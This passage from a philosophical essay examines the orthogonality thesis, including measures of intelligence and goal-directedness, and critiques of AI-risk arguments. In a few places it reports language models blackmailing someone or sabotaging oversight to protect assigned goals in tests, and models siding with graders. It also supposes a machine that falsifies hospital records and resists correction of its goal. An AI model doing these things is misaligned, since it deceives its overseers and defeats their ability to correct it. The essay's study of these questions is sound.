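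The same translation gives a less tidy result for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would now give that place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5. It is hard to say whether this is the old goal or a similar new one. De Blanc also admits that his method is ad hoc, covers only simple models and would take too much computation for large ones. Hutter's AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want machines to change things in the world, and a machine whose only goal is its reward signal may tamper with that signal.

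A better theory of physics is a bigger problem for a goal about phlogiston than for one about paperclips. People have used the word "paperclip" to make successful predictions, such as which objects will hold ten sheets together, and the better theory has to explain why those predictions worked. It therefore has to include something that corresponds to paperclips, even if the boundaries are fuzzy. It need not include anything that corresponds to phlogiston. It may be unclear whether a paperclip maximizer would count a paperclip made of pure light, but it would still clearly want a boxful of ordinary ones.

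De Blanc imagined that programmers would build in the translation before they turned the machine on. The rule for handling new concepts would then be part of the machine's goal, and two machines that both start out wanting phlogiston could have different goals because their rules differ. Defenders of the thesis can accept this, but they then need to show that intelligent agents can also have more or less any *rule* of this kind, which the paperclip example alone doesn't establish.

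### How intelligent is an agent that ignores rewards?

"Intelligence" has as many rival definitions as "goal". Some psychologists define it by what a person can do now, and others by the ability to learn. A young child might count as less intelligent than an adult by the first definition but more intelligent by the second.

The best-known general definition in AI comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π:

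Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 2^10 ≈ 1,000 times the weight of one that takes 20. On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

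The formula doesn't include the agent's own final goal. Legg and Hutter considered letting designers build a goal into each agent, but that would limit the agent to a single goal. Instead, they give agents goals as trainers do with animals, by rewarding some results and not others. An agent scores well if it gets a lot of reward.

Measuring intelligence by reward is awkward for the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that ignores rewards can score 0 however well it pursues some other goal. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extend Legg and Hutter's measure to environments that can also punish. Each environment then has a mirror image with rewards and punishments swapped. They show how to choose the programming language used to weight environments so that each has the same weight as its mirror image. An agent that ignores rewards behaves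 the same way in both, so its gains and losses cancel and its total score is exactly 0.

A paperclip maximizer that ignores the reward signal could be capable of building Dyson spheres and still get the same reward score as a machine that presses one button forever. If "intelligence" means this score, then no agent that ignores rewards is intelligent, and the weak form of the thesis is false for every goal that would lead an agent to ignore them.

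An agent that actively seeks punishment gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could drop the minus sign, just as one might suspect that someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test knows the answers. They say this would fit Bostrom's thesis better, although they regard both versions of the measure as equally valid. Dropping the sign would turn a score of −0.8 into 0.8, but it would barely change the paperclip maximizer's score, which is close to 0.

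The maximizer would do better if a high score helped it make paperclips, for example if the testers promised a wire factory to any machine that did well. In effect, Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent pursues a goal in exchange for something it wants, which is how Yudkowsky's strong form already compares agents. A paperclip maximizer that gets 0 because it isn't trying is like a bored student who leaves an exam blank. Bostrom's "instrumental intelligence" is about what an agent could achieve, so a fair test has to give the agent a reason to try.

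A second problem is that the weights depend on the programming language. Alexander and Hutter note that one could measure chess ability by choosing a language in which chess is especially easy to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the basis for Legg and Hutter's weights, which is their appeal to the principle that simpler hypotheses are better.

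The choice of weights can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose one machine gets 0.9 of the available reward in a maze and 0.3 at chess, and another gets 0.3 in the maze and 0.9 at chess. If the maze has a weight of 1/4 and chess a weight of 1/16, the first machine scores about 0.24 and the second about 0.13. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. So there may be no single correct ranking of all agents, as Müller and Cannon suspected, and if there isn't, the phrase "any level of intelligence" is not quite right. But a machine that gets 0.95 at both tasks beats the other two on any weights. Similarly, an agent that is better than people at virtually everything is highly intelligent on any reasonable choice of weights, so the weak form of the thesis doesn't need a complete ranking.

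### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in saying something has a goal when this helps us predict what it will do. This approach, which he called the intentional stance, doesn't require finding the goal inside the agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

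They start with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes towards it 80% of the time. They build a model of a mouse that wants cheese but sometimes errs, and adjust its error rate to predict the real mouse as well as possible. They score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The calculation has three steps:

1. The best model expects the mouse to go towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
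2. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Its score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
3. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. An agent also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

This rules out the stone and the agent whose goal is to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues measure goals in terms of results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the agent's own actions. Otherwise every agent that behaves predictably would get the highest possible score for wanting to act as it does. For the same reason, they warn that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would be uninformative.

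It is harder to rule out the champion who wants to lose. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese predicts the behaviour of both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This adopts the normative assumption that agents tend to get what they want and not its opposite, which seems a small concession.

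The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which are also difficult to tell from the means to them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant result only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the distant one. Suppose a machine can make people healthy next month only by delivering medicine tomorrow. Its behaviour will be at least as good evidence that it aims to deliver medicine as that it aims to make people healthy. The obvious test is to change the circumstances, for instance by letting the machine discover that the medicine doesn't work, and see whether it still delivers it.

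The measure doesn't yet include such tests. It applies only to the circumstances in which researchers observe the agent, and a small change in behaviour can change the score a lot if it takes the agent somewhere new. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that real goals might be those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change, but they leave this for future work. The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers think to include as possible goals. In one of their experiments, an agent in a small grid got a reward for reaching any of several squares and always went to the nearest ones. When there were many such squares, its behaviour was weak evidence that it wanted to reach any square in the set, but strong evidence that it wanted to reach the nearest ones.

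### Is a goal a part of the machine?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope contrast two views of goals. Goal realists think an AI's goal is a real thing inside it that explains its behaviour, perhaps in a "goal slot" whose contents one could replace without altering the rest of the AI. Goal reductionists, among whom Belrose and Pope count Dennett, think an AI learns many habits for different situations, and that people then describe some patterns in its behaviour as goals.

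Belrose and Pope are reductionists about goals. They imagine a hospital computer that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Something inside it could be called an objective. But if it considers an enormous number of plans, they expect it to choose something like having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Because it learned its estimates from old medical plans, it favours plans with features that made past plans seem safe, not cunning ways to prevent lawsuits.

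Their other example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since in a pond full of flies either aim would lead to the same snaps. He thought natural selection couldn't explain why a frog has one aim and not the other, and partly for this reason he rejected the theory. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has a single, perfectly precise aim.

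They seem right about the frog, but even if "what does the frog really want?" has no answer, there is still an answer to what it would do if someone filled the pond with black pellets. The same is true of the game-playing agent that ran to the right when researchers moved its coin. Whether or not it had an inner goal, its training had not determined what it would do in the new levels. Belrose and Pope think selection and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, but this is less reassuring for a machine powerful enough to create situations nobody has met before.

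The hospital computer fails because its estimates are crude, so it doesn't rule out a machine that pursues a simple objective well either. If it could accurately forecast the consequences of every plan, and considered plans of every kind, it would choose ones that prevented lawsuits, however strange they were. Belrose and Pope may well be right that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a machine, but that doesn't make the machine impossible or its description meaningless.

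Their main objection to the counting argument doesn't depend on reductionism. Belrose later explained that the section on goals was a fallback for readers who thought that treating goals as real inner objects could rescue the argument. A reductionist can still accept the weak form of the orthogonality thesis by taking it to mean that some highly intelligent system could behave, in a very wide range of circumstances, as a paperclip maximizer would.

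### Do today's models act on consistent goals?

If a goal is whatever best predicts a system's behaviour across changed circumstances, researchers can check whether existing systems have goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable language models they tested had fewer circular preferences, but these preferences were between hypothetical outcomes. In newer studies, researchers ask models to make decisions.

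Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all now well behind the best. The researchers separately asked the models how likely the illness was, because they faced the same problem as we did with Ann and Ben. Suppose a model prefers diagnosing an illness to ruling it out. If it thinks the probability of illness is 0.5, it must consider a missed illness at least as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the probability is 0.2, it must consider a missed illness at least 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as bad.

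They then looked for the costs that best explained each model's choices, and checked how often the model chose what those costs and its stated beliefs implied. The models could have failed this test, even though any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function, because it allowed only the relative costs of missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals, and most patterns of choices don't fit any such costs. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. All of them struggled to describe the costs that explained their own choices, or to adopt different ones when asked. So a model's account of its goals is poor evidence of what they are, at least for these tasks.

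The method still assumes that the probability a model reports is the one that guides its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) takes a more direct approach in a simple grid world. It estimates an agent's beliefs from both its internal activity and its reports, infers its preferences from its behaviour, and then tests whether its actions fit those beliefs and preferences. Having two independent sources of evidence about beliefs makes it harder to explain away an odd choice by inventing an odd belief.

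Other results are mixed. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), several models chose between economic options much as a textbook rational agent would, but features with no economic meaning also affected their choices. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose which goals to pursue. People who did the same task explored gradually and differed a lot from each other. Most of the models either stuck to one solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. A model can therefore have stable habits in choosing goals without choosing as people do.

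More dramatic evidence comes from tests in which models have blackmailed someone or sabotaged oversight to protect a goal that researchers gave them in their instructions. A model may protect such a goal because it wants to follow instructions or is playing a part, so the goal needn't be a final one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents the same choice between a goal and a harm in three different ways. If a model protected the goal under one wording and gave it up under another, the goal would be a poor guide to what the model would do next.

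### How much vagueness can each version tolerate?

We can reasonably treat having a goal as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) scores a system 0 if it only reacts to its surroundings, 1 if it can state a goal but is easily diverted from it, 2 if it keeps to a goal within a single context, and 3 if it does so despite distractions. A thermostat, a frog and a language model might all be borderline cases.

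The weak form of the thesis can tolerate many borderline cases because it needs only one clear example for each goal. We can even describe the paperclip example without using the word "goal", as a machine that accurately forecasts how many paperclips each of a vast range of plans would produce and carries out the plan with the highest forecast. Someone might think such a machine is impossible, but they would have to understand the description to think so.

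The strong form also requires a difference between wanting paperclips and making them for pay. That difference is clear enough: if the agents learned that the aliens had stopped paying, the one working for pay would look for other work, while the one that wanted paperclips would keep making them. It is less clear what either agent would do after a revolution in physics, so the strong form is vague about agents that expect one.

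The independence reading is the hardest to make clear, because it requires every agent in some population to have a goal that we could compare with its intelligence. If a model's behaviour fits different goals under different wordings, then "the probability that its final goal is *g*" has no definite meaning for that model. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing something measurable, such as the choices that different models make on the same tests. But they are then testing whether those choices are independent of ability, and they need a further argument to conclude anything about final goals.

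The likelihood reading doesn't need as precise a notion of "final goal". People can often tell that they don't want an AI to behave a certain way without knowing its exact final goal, or whether it has one. For example, people could decide that the Hugging Face hacking was unwelcome without knowing what the hackers ultimately wanted.

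## Do arguments about AI risk treat the weak claim as if it were a stronger one?

Anyone who wants to show that AI is dangerous has to argue that bad goals are likely enough to worry about. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that they are possible. Belrose accuses Bostrom of treating the possibility as a probability, and other critics say that people who worry about AI do this all the time. The critics are right that the weak form can't support a conclusion about likelihood by itself, but we have to check what people have written to know whether they use it that way.

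### Where the term "motte-and-bailey" comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the manoeuvre after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, with only a ditch or similar barrier for protection. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when pressed hard, and return when the attackers give up. Similarly, someone can enjoy an exciting claim, retreat to a dull one when challenged, and go back to the exciting one later.

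One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault's remark that truth "is already power". Foucault also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition throughout the passage, which left some mundane observations about institutions. The term later spread through Scott Alexander's blog. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) uses the example of the slogan that reality is socially constructed. The slogan has an uncontroversial meaning, such as that people from different cultures may disagree about whether a bluish-green shade is blue or green.

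Shackel's crossing-out can also test arguments about AI. We can replace the words "orthogonality thesis" in an argument with Arbital's basic wording, that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", and see whether the conclusion still follows from the argument's premises. If it doesn't, the writer has treated the weak claim as a stronger one.

Shackel later explained that he meant the term to describe a doctrine, not a fallacy in a single argument. Critics can therefore fault a shared doctrine even when one believer makes the bold claim and another defends the modest one. This makes it easier to accuse a whole community, but also to accuse it unfairly, because any large group includes people who overstate things.

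### Three claims under one name

Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* applies Shackel's motte-and-bailey image to the orthogonality thesis, with two baileys instead of one. The motte is the weak form of the thesis. The "inner bailey" is the claim that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The "outer bailey" is the independence reading, from which people infer that disaster is almost certain.

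Cooper finds the inner bailey plausible but argues that it needs its own evidence, and describes several ways most advanced AIs might end up with acceptable goals. Such goals might be about as easy to build in as any others, and nearly all developers would prefer them. The most practical route to advanced AI might be to copy evolved brains, along with their motives. Or a machine might have to acquire some sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well.

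As evidence that people confuse the claims, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives three examples from prominent effective altruists. They are not equally good:

- David Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper comparing resilient foods with work on advanced AI, write that an AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom. This fails the substitution test, because the fact that an AI could have any goal doesn't tell us which goals to expect.
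- William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, describes a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and says that the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. The quoted sentences don't mention orthogonality, and an AI could have different aims without being a threat. Cooper also admits to not remembering whether Bostrom made the claim himself.
- Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think so. This is a counting argument. It may be a bad one, but Miles is at least arguing for the step from possibility to likelihood.

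Cooper's two polls, described earlier, are weaker evidence than any of these. Both samples were small, and the results were nearly opposite: 14 of 16 people chose little or no relationship in the first poll, and 10 of 13 chose theoretical possibility in the second. If both polls had measured the same opinion, chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand times, even if the other three people in the second poll all chose "no relationship". So either the wording or the early comment that called one of the answers clearly false probably changed the results.

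The polls also can't show that anyone equivocates. Someone who always takes the thesis to be about independence has misunderstood Bostrom but isn't switching between two claims. And some people who choose "no relationship" may not hold the view that worries Cooper. Byrnes commented that he accepts something like "no relationship" across all possible intelligent algorithms. But he thinks an AI made by human programmers is much less likely to have a randomly selected goal, since the programmers will be trying to give it a good one.

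Byrnes also doubted that many people think orthogonality is the reason to work on AI safety. He listed well-known writers who rely on other arguments, such as instrumental convergence or the danger of an arms race. Cooper answered that the concern was about non-experts, who decide where to donate and which careers to recommend. Two readers supported Cooper. One had believed until then that the thesis was the main reason researchers were worried. The other had never distinguished "no known law relates intelligence to motives" from "almost no correlation", and blamed the word "orthogonality", which brings to mind vectors at right angles. These comments show that the name misleads some people, but not how many.

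### The passage about the digits of pi

Belrose's main evidence is from *Superintelligence* (2014), which she says changed many people's careers, including her own. Bostrom writes that, given the orthogonality thesis, "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. He leaves open whether people could deliberately build one that values human welfare, but says it is "no less possible", and "technically a lot easier", to build one that values only the digits of pi. He writes that "this suggests" that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal".

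Belrose reads this as an inference from possibility to probability. She argues that Bostrom would otherwise hardly need to mention the orthogonality thesis, because it is such a weak claim. Someone in the same discussion replied that Bostrom makes two separate points. One is that nobody can take good values for granted, and the other is that simple goals are technically easier to build, which would make them more likely. This defender still thought Bostrom should have warned readers about the fallacy and deserves part of the blame if they commit it.

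Bostrom's wording favours the defender, because "technically a lot easier" gives a reason to expect simple goals, whether or not it is a good one. If he had written only "no less possible", the inference he introduces with "this suggests" would be a plain fallacy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, about a similar remark in his 2012 paper, that this kind of reason doesn't fit the independence reading well, because it implies a pattern in the goals that AIs will have.

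Even if simple goals are easier to build, people won't necessarily build them. A car is easier to build without brakes, but nobody expects the next new car to lack them. Bostrom allows for this with the condition "absent a special effort". Leading AI companies now make considerable efforts to shape their models' behaviour, so the passage matters for their models mainly if those efforts fail.

### Are simple goals still easier to build?

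Bostrom's premise is plausible for a machine whose programmers write its goal in code. A short program can calculate digits of pi, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human welfare. Developers of today's models don't write the goal in code. To produce a model whose only goal was to calculate pi, they would have to train away nearly everything it had learned from human writing about what people want. Bostrom's defender also rejected the premise and expected Bostrom's arguments for it to look weak in hindsight.

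A narrower version is easier to believe. "Get a high score" is a simple aim compared with whatever the developers hoped to teach with the scores, and it fits the training at least as well. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. But this aim would be a predictable result of a particular training method, rather than random in the way Bostrom's passage suggests. Researchers can also test for it.

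Someone could also defend the premise by arguing that intelligent systems compress what they know into simpler concepts, and that they will simplify their goals in the same way. A very intelligent machine might then drift towards a goal as simple as making paperclips, whatever its developers had taught it. But more intelligent creatures also think about more things. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, and a great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. So a system's goals as a whole might become more complex even if each one became simpler.

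So Bostrom probably didn't commit the fallacy that Belrose describes, but he relied on a premise that fits trained models badly.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for AI risk contains a different equivocation, on the word "intelligence". They think its first premise, about superintelligent AI escaping human control, is true of *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. They think its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is true of *instrumental* intelligence. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

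Müller and Cannon don't think it helps the argument for AI risk to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they argue, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up, so a superintelligence presumably could too.

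If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about escaping control is the doubtful one. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human but endangers nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could have this thought but not the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go.

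Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. When a paperclip maximizer works out how to escape human control, it is working out how to get more paperclips. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since humans can reflect on theirs. But he expects the machine to keep its goal in most situations, because of the argument from stability.

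He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two ways a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may also be able to conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, could be true or false depending on what "negative utility" means. If it means "fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and an intelligent machine won't believe it. If it means "more violations of the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that the claim is true without caring.

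One of Müller and Cannon's illustrations supports Häggström. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general sees the wider picture, but she has changed only her means, and her final goal is still to win the war. A machine that considers what would happen if someone turned it off is doing the same thing. It can take more and more of the world into account in this way without considering whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

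Häggström admits that his reply would fail if the argument from moral realism were sound. He doubts that it is but gives it some probability, so he thinks this possibility lowers the risk of catastrophe without eliminating it. This is consistent with the conclusion of the argument for AI risk, which is only that the risk is above zero.

That conclusion is very modest, because even a risk of one in a trillion is above zero. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%, but he gets this estimate from arguments that fill a book. Even if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, we can't infer from the two premises whether the risk is large, because the second is only about which goals an AI could have.

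### Who holds the stronger claim?

lumpenspace's April 2026 essay, which argued from competition between agents, also makes this charge. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes "logical orthogonality", which is close to the weak form, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that silly goals remain a plausible outcome when people train AIs in practice and the AIs modify themselves and compete. lumpenspace accepts the first and says that arguments for doom usually need the second. On this view, the paperclip maximizer fairly illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but it also leads people to assume without argument that a silly goal would survive endless reflection.

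Several commenters asked who actually held the views the essay attacked. For example, the essay says that "orthogonalist circles" assume an agent can keep its goal without difficulty while its understanding of the world changes. One commenter replied that the difficulty of doing so is central to the usual case for worrying about AI, and asked where these circles were. lumpenspace asked in return how else anyone could expect an agent with an arbitrary goal to beat rivals that simply pursue power. The commenter said that if you infer people's premises from their conclusions, you still have to check that they hold those premises. The commenter's own premise was instead that competition doesn't always decide which goals survive.

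The same commenter also accepted a claim much stronger than the weak form, that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a valueless goal, but said that this claim depends on many further arguments. Someone can honestly believe both a weak claim and a strong one. They equivocate only if they offer the weak claim as sufficient reason for the strong one.

A participant more sympathetic to the essay couldn't give a specific example but described a familiar pattern. Someone suggests that an AI would adopt a complex, interesting goal instead of something like paperclips, and others answer, "but orthogonality thesis!" This is a fair reply to someone who thinks an intelligent AI *must* have interesting goals, but not to someone who thinks it probably will. We can't tell which claim was made without seeing the exchange, so another participant sensibly suggested writing down one or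 two real cases.

Context matters too, as an exchange in the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* shows. One commenter quoted an argument that Yudkowsky had made to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in ability, and concluded that AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". The commenter objected that this doesn't show how likely AI is to be harmful, just as we can infer almost nothing about the cars engineers will make from the fact that they could in principle give cars any goals. Someone else then pointed out that in his next sentence, which the commenter hadn't seen, Yudkowsky says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be hard to solve.

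That weakens the accusation but doesn't entirely remove it. Yudkowsky's "by default" still depends on a premise about which goals AIs will have if nobody takes special care, and even his defenders disagreed about what the phrase meant. One took it to refer to a randomly chosen AI, and another to AI development without any concerted effort to reduce the risk. Ordinary commercial development isn't random, so the two could have very different results.

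The critics in 2026 weren't always clear about their own claim either. lumpenspace argues in the essay that we shouldn't *expect* a reflective AI to keep a thin goal, but a note added at the top made it sound as if no superintelligence *could* keep a stupid one. A commenter asked which claim lumpenspace meant. The second contradicts the weak form, which lumpenspace accepts. Another participant suspected that lumpenspace, too, was defending a modest claim, that silly goals are unlikely to last, while advancing a bold one, that whatever a superintelligence ended up wanting would be good.

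### What does the weak form support?

Cooper concludes that the thesis, properly understood, has almost no practical relevance. Geraschenko had similarly worried that it was "true-but-useless". This seems too harsh, because the weak form is a useful reply to people who expect intelligence to make a machine good. One commenter on Cooper's post said that no sane person ever thought misaligned AI was logically impossible. That may be true, but people can rely on an assumption they would never defend.

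On a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, the AI researcher Craig Kaplan said that an intelligent entity becomes more thoughtful as it gets smarter. He expects a superintelligence to be smart enough to realise that killing everybody isn't a good purpose. Kaplan also puts the chance of doom at 10%, so he doesn't think good behaviour is guaranteed, and the weak form alone can't refute him. But if the weak form is true, he can't reach his conclusion from the machine's intelligence alone, and he also needs evidence about how people will build the machine.

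The weak form is also a reason for hope, though people mention this less often. "Almost any goal" includes curing diseases and helping people to live as they choose, so a superintelligence with good goals is possible. Häggström describes an AI's goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects, and may eventually settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can settle almost anywhere, which gives designers a great deal of freedom, whereas they would have no say in the result if every superintelligence had to obey a single objective morality.

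People might not like that morality. Häggström mentions Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers it ought to create as much pleasure as possible. It would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

Since an intelligent machine can have almost any goal, a failed attempt to build a good AI won't correct itself just because the machine gets smarter. Suppose developers want a machine that cures patients, but accidentally build one whose only goal is to increase the number of patients the hospital records as cured. As it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at understanding what the developers meant, and also at falsifying the records. If it considers adopting the goal they intended, it will judge the change by how many recorded cures would result, and will normally refuse. The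 weak form is only the claim that such a machine is possible. The reason to expect it to refuse comes from the argument from stability. Together they mean that developers can't safely get a goal roughly right and rely on the machine to correct it, so they have to find the mistake themselves while they can still change the machine.

Häggström does describe a case where a rough approximation might be enough. There could be a moderate number of goals that a superintelligence might settle on, each attracting goals that start out close to it. Developers would then have to work out which of these goals are good and start the machine close enough to a good one.

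## What would make a claim about arbitrary goals clear and testable?

Häggström suggests that a superintelligence's goal might drift for a while and then settle. He may be right, but nobody could check this without deciding which machines the claim covers and how to tell that a goal has settled. Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis both make claims that leave out details like these. Philosophers have proposed several standards for clear and testable claims. None of them is enough on its own to judge the thesis, but they help identify the missing details.

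### Can a claim mean something if nobody can test it?

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, held that a sentence is true or false only if logic and definitions settle it, or if experience could test it at least in principle. *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* summarizes this view. A. J. Ayer brought the idea to English readers in 1936 as the verification principle, and used it to dismiss metaphysics as nonsense. A critic might try to dismiss the orthogonality thesis in the same way, since nobody can observe a mind that is merely possible.

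But the principle turned out to be very hard to state. Ayer counted a claim as verifiable if, combined with other premises, it implied some observation that those premises didn't imply alone, even if observation couldn't settle the claim completely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains, any sentence passes this test. For example, "Justice is heavier than Tuesday" and the premise "If justice is heavier than Tuesday, the kettle is boiling" together imply that the kettle is boiling. The premise alone doesn't imply this, so the nonsense counts as verifiable.

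Ayer then required the added premises to be true by definition or verifiable in their own right. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church found a way round this too. Let O₁, O₂ and O₃ be three unrelated observation statements, let S be any sentence at all, and consider:

(not O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not S).

1. Suppose O₁ is true. The first half is then false, so the second half must be true, and O₃ follows. The whole formula therefore counts as verifiable.
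2. Suppose instead that S is true. The second half is then false, so the first half must be true, and O₂ follows. S has now implied an observation with the help of a verifiable premise, so S counts as verifiable as well.

If O₂ happens to follow from the formula alone, the second step fails, but then "not S" passes the test instead.

The philosopher Karl Popper had other objections to the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes. The principle would make "all swans are white" meaningless, along with most scientific laws, because nobody can check every swan. It would also make itself meaningless, because no observation could verify it.

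Some philosophers still defend a weaker version of the verifiability criterion. Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, argues that a sentence is meaningful if some evidence would raise or lower its probability, given a choice of language and reasonable starting probabilities. Different choices can lead to different verdicts. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis should pass on most of them, since each capable machine that reliably pursued an odd goal would make it a little more probable. Leitgeb also quotes an example from Elliott Sober, who thinks a sentence can be meaningful without being testable. "Undetectable angels exist" is untestable, but we understand it and know what follows from it.

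### What could count against "there exists"?

Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, not sense from nonsense. He thought a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. A claim that something exists can be proved by a single example, but no number of failed searches refutes it.

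Popper's example is the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets will summon the Devil if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. *Karl Popper*, a forum thread that Pelle started in 2019, quotes the example in full. A successful recital would confirm the claim, but a failed one wouldn't refute it, because there would still be other poems and places to try. Popper called the claim metaphysical, but he understood it and believed it was false. He thought people could reject such claims on grounds other than observation.

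The weak form is even harder to test than the claim about the Devil, because it says that a possible mind exists for almost any goal and any level of intelligence. A working paperclip maximizer of human intelligence would confirm only one combination of goal and intelligence, and a failure to build one would refute nothing. So no finite number of observations could prove or refute the weak form. *Between analytic and empirical*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that people can reasonably hold untestable opinions about the world, but that these are less reliable than well-tested scientific theories. That seems the right attitude to the weak form if it is about physically possible minds, and it supports Christiano's surprise at readers who were 99% sure.

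Popper's example also weakens the argument from the number of possible minds. He noted that the claim about the Devil is almost certain to be true in a large enough universe, presumably because the right creature will appear after the right words somewhere by chance. That wouldn't show that any poem has the power to summon anything. Among 2^1,000,000 candidate minds, some will likewise make paperclips brilliantly for a while by luck. The thesis requires a mind whose skill reliably serves its goal, and large numbers alone don't show that one exists.

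An existence claim can still be refuted indirectly, by a well-tested law that contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. Physicists therefore don't need to search the universe for one. A well-tested law linking intelligence to goals would refute the weak form in the same way. A single machine could refute such a law, provided the critics who propose it say how intelligent the machine has to be.

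Popper also thought that "there is an X" becomes testable when it is changed to "there is an X at Y", because people then know where to look. "A paperclip maximizer is possible" gives no place to look, so a testable version would be "This training method will turn this model into one that keeps making paperclips after people stop paying it to". He allowed that an untestable theory could become testable later, as Copernicus's theory did when astronomers worked out how to check it.

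### Replacing a vague word, or doing without it

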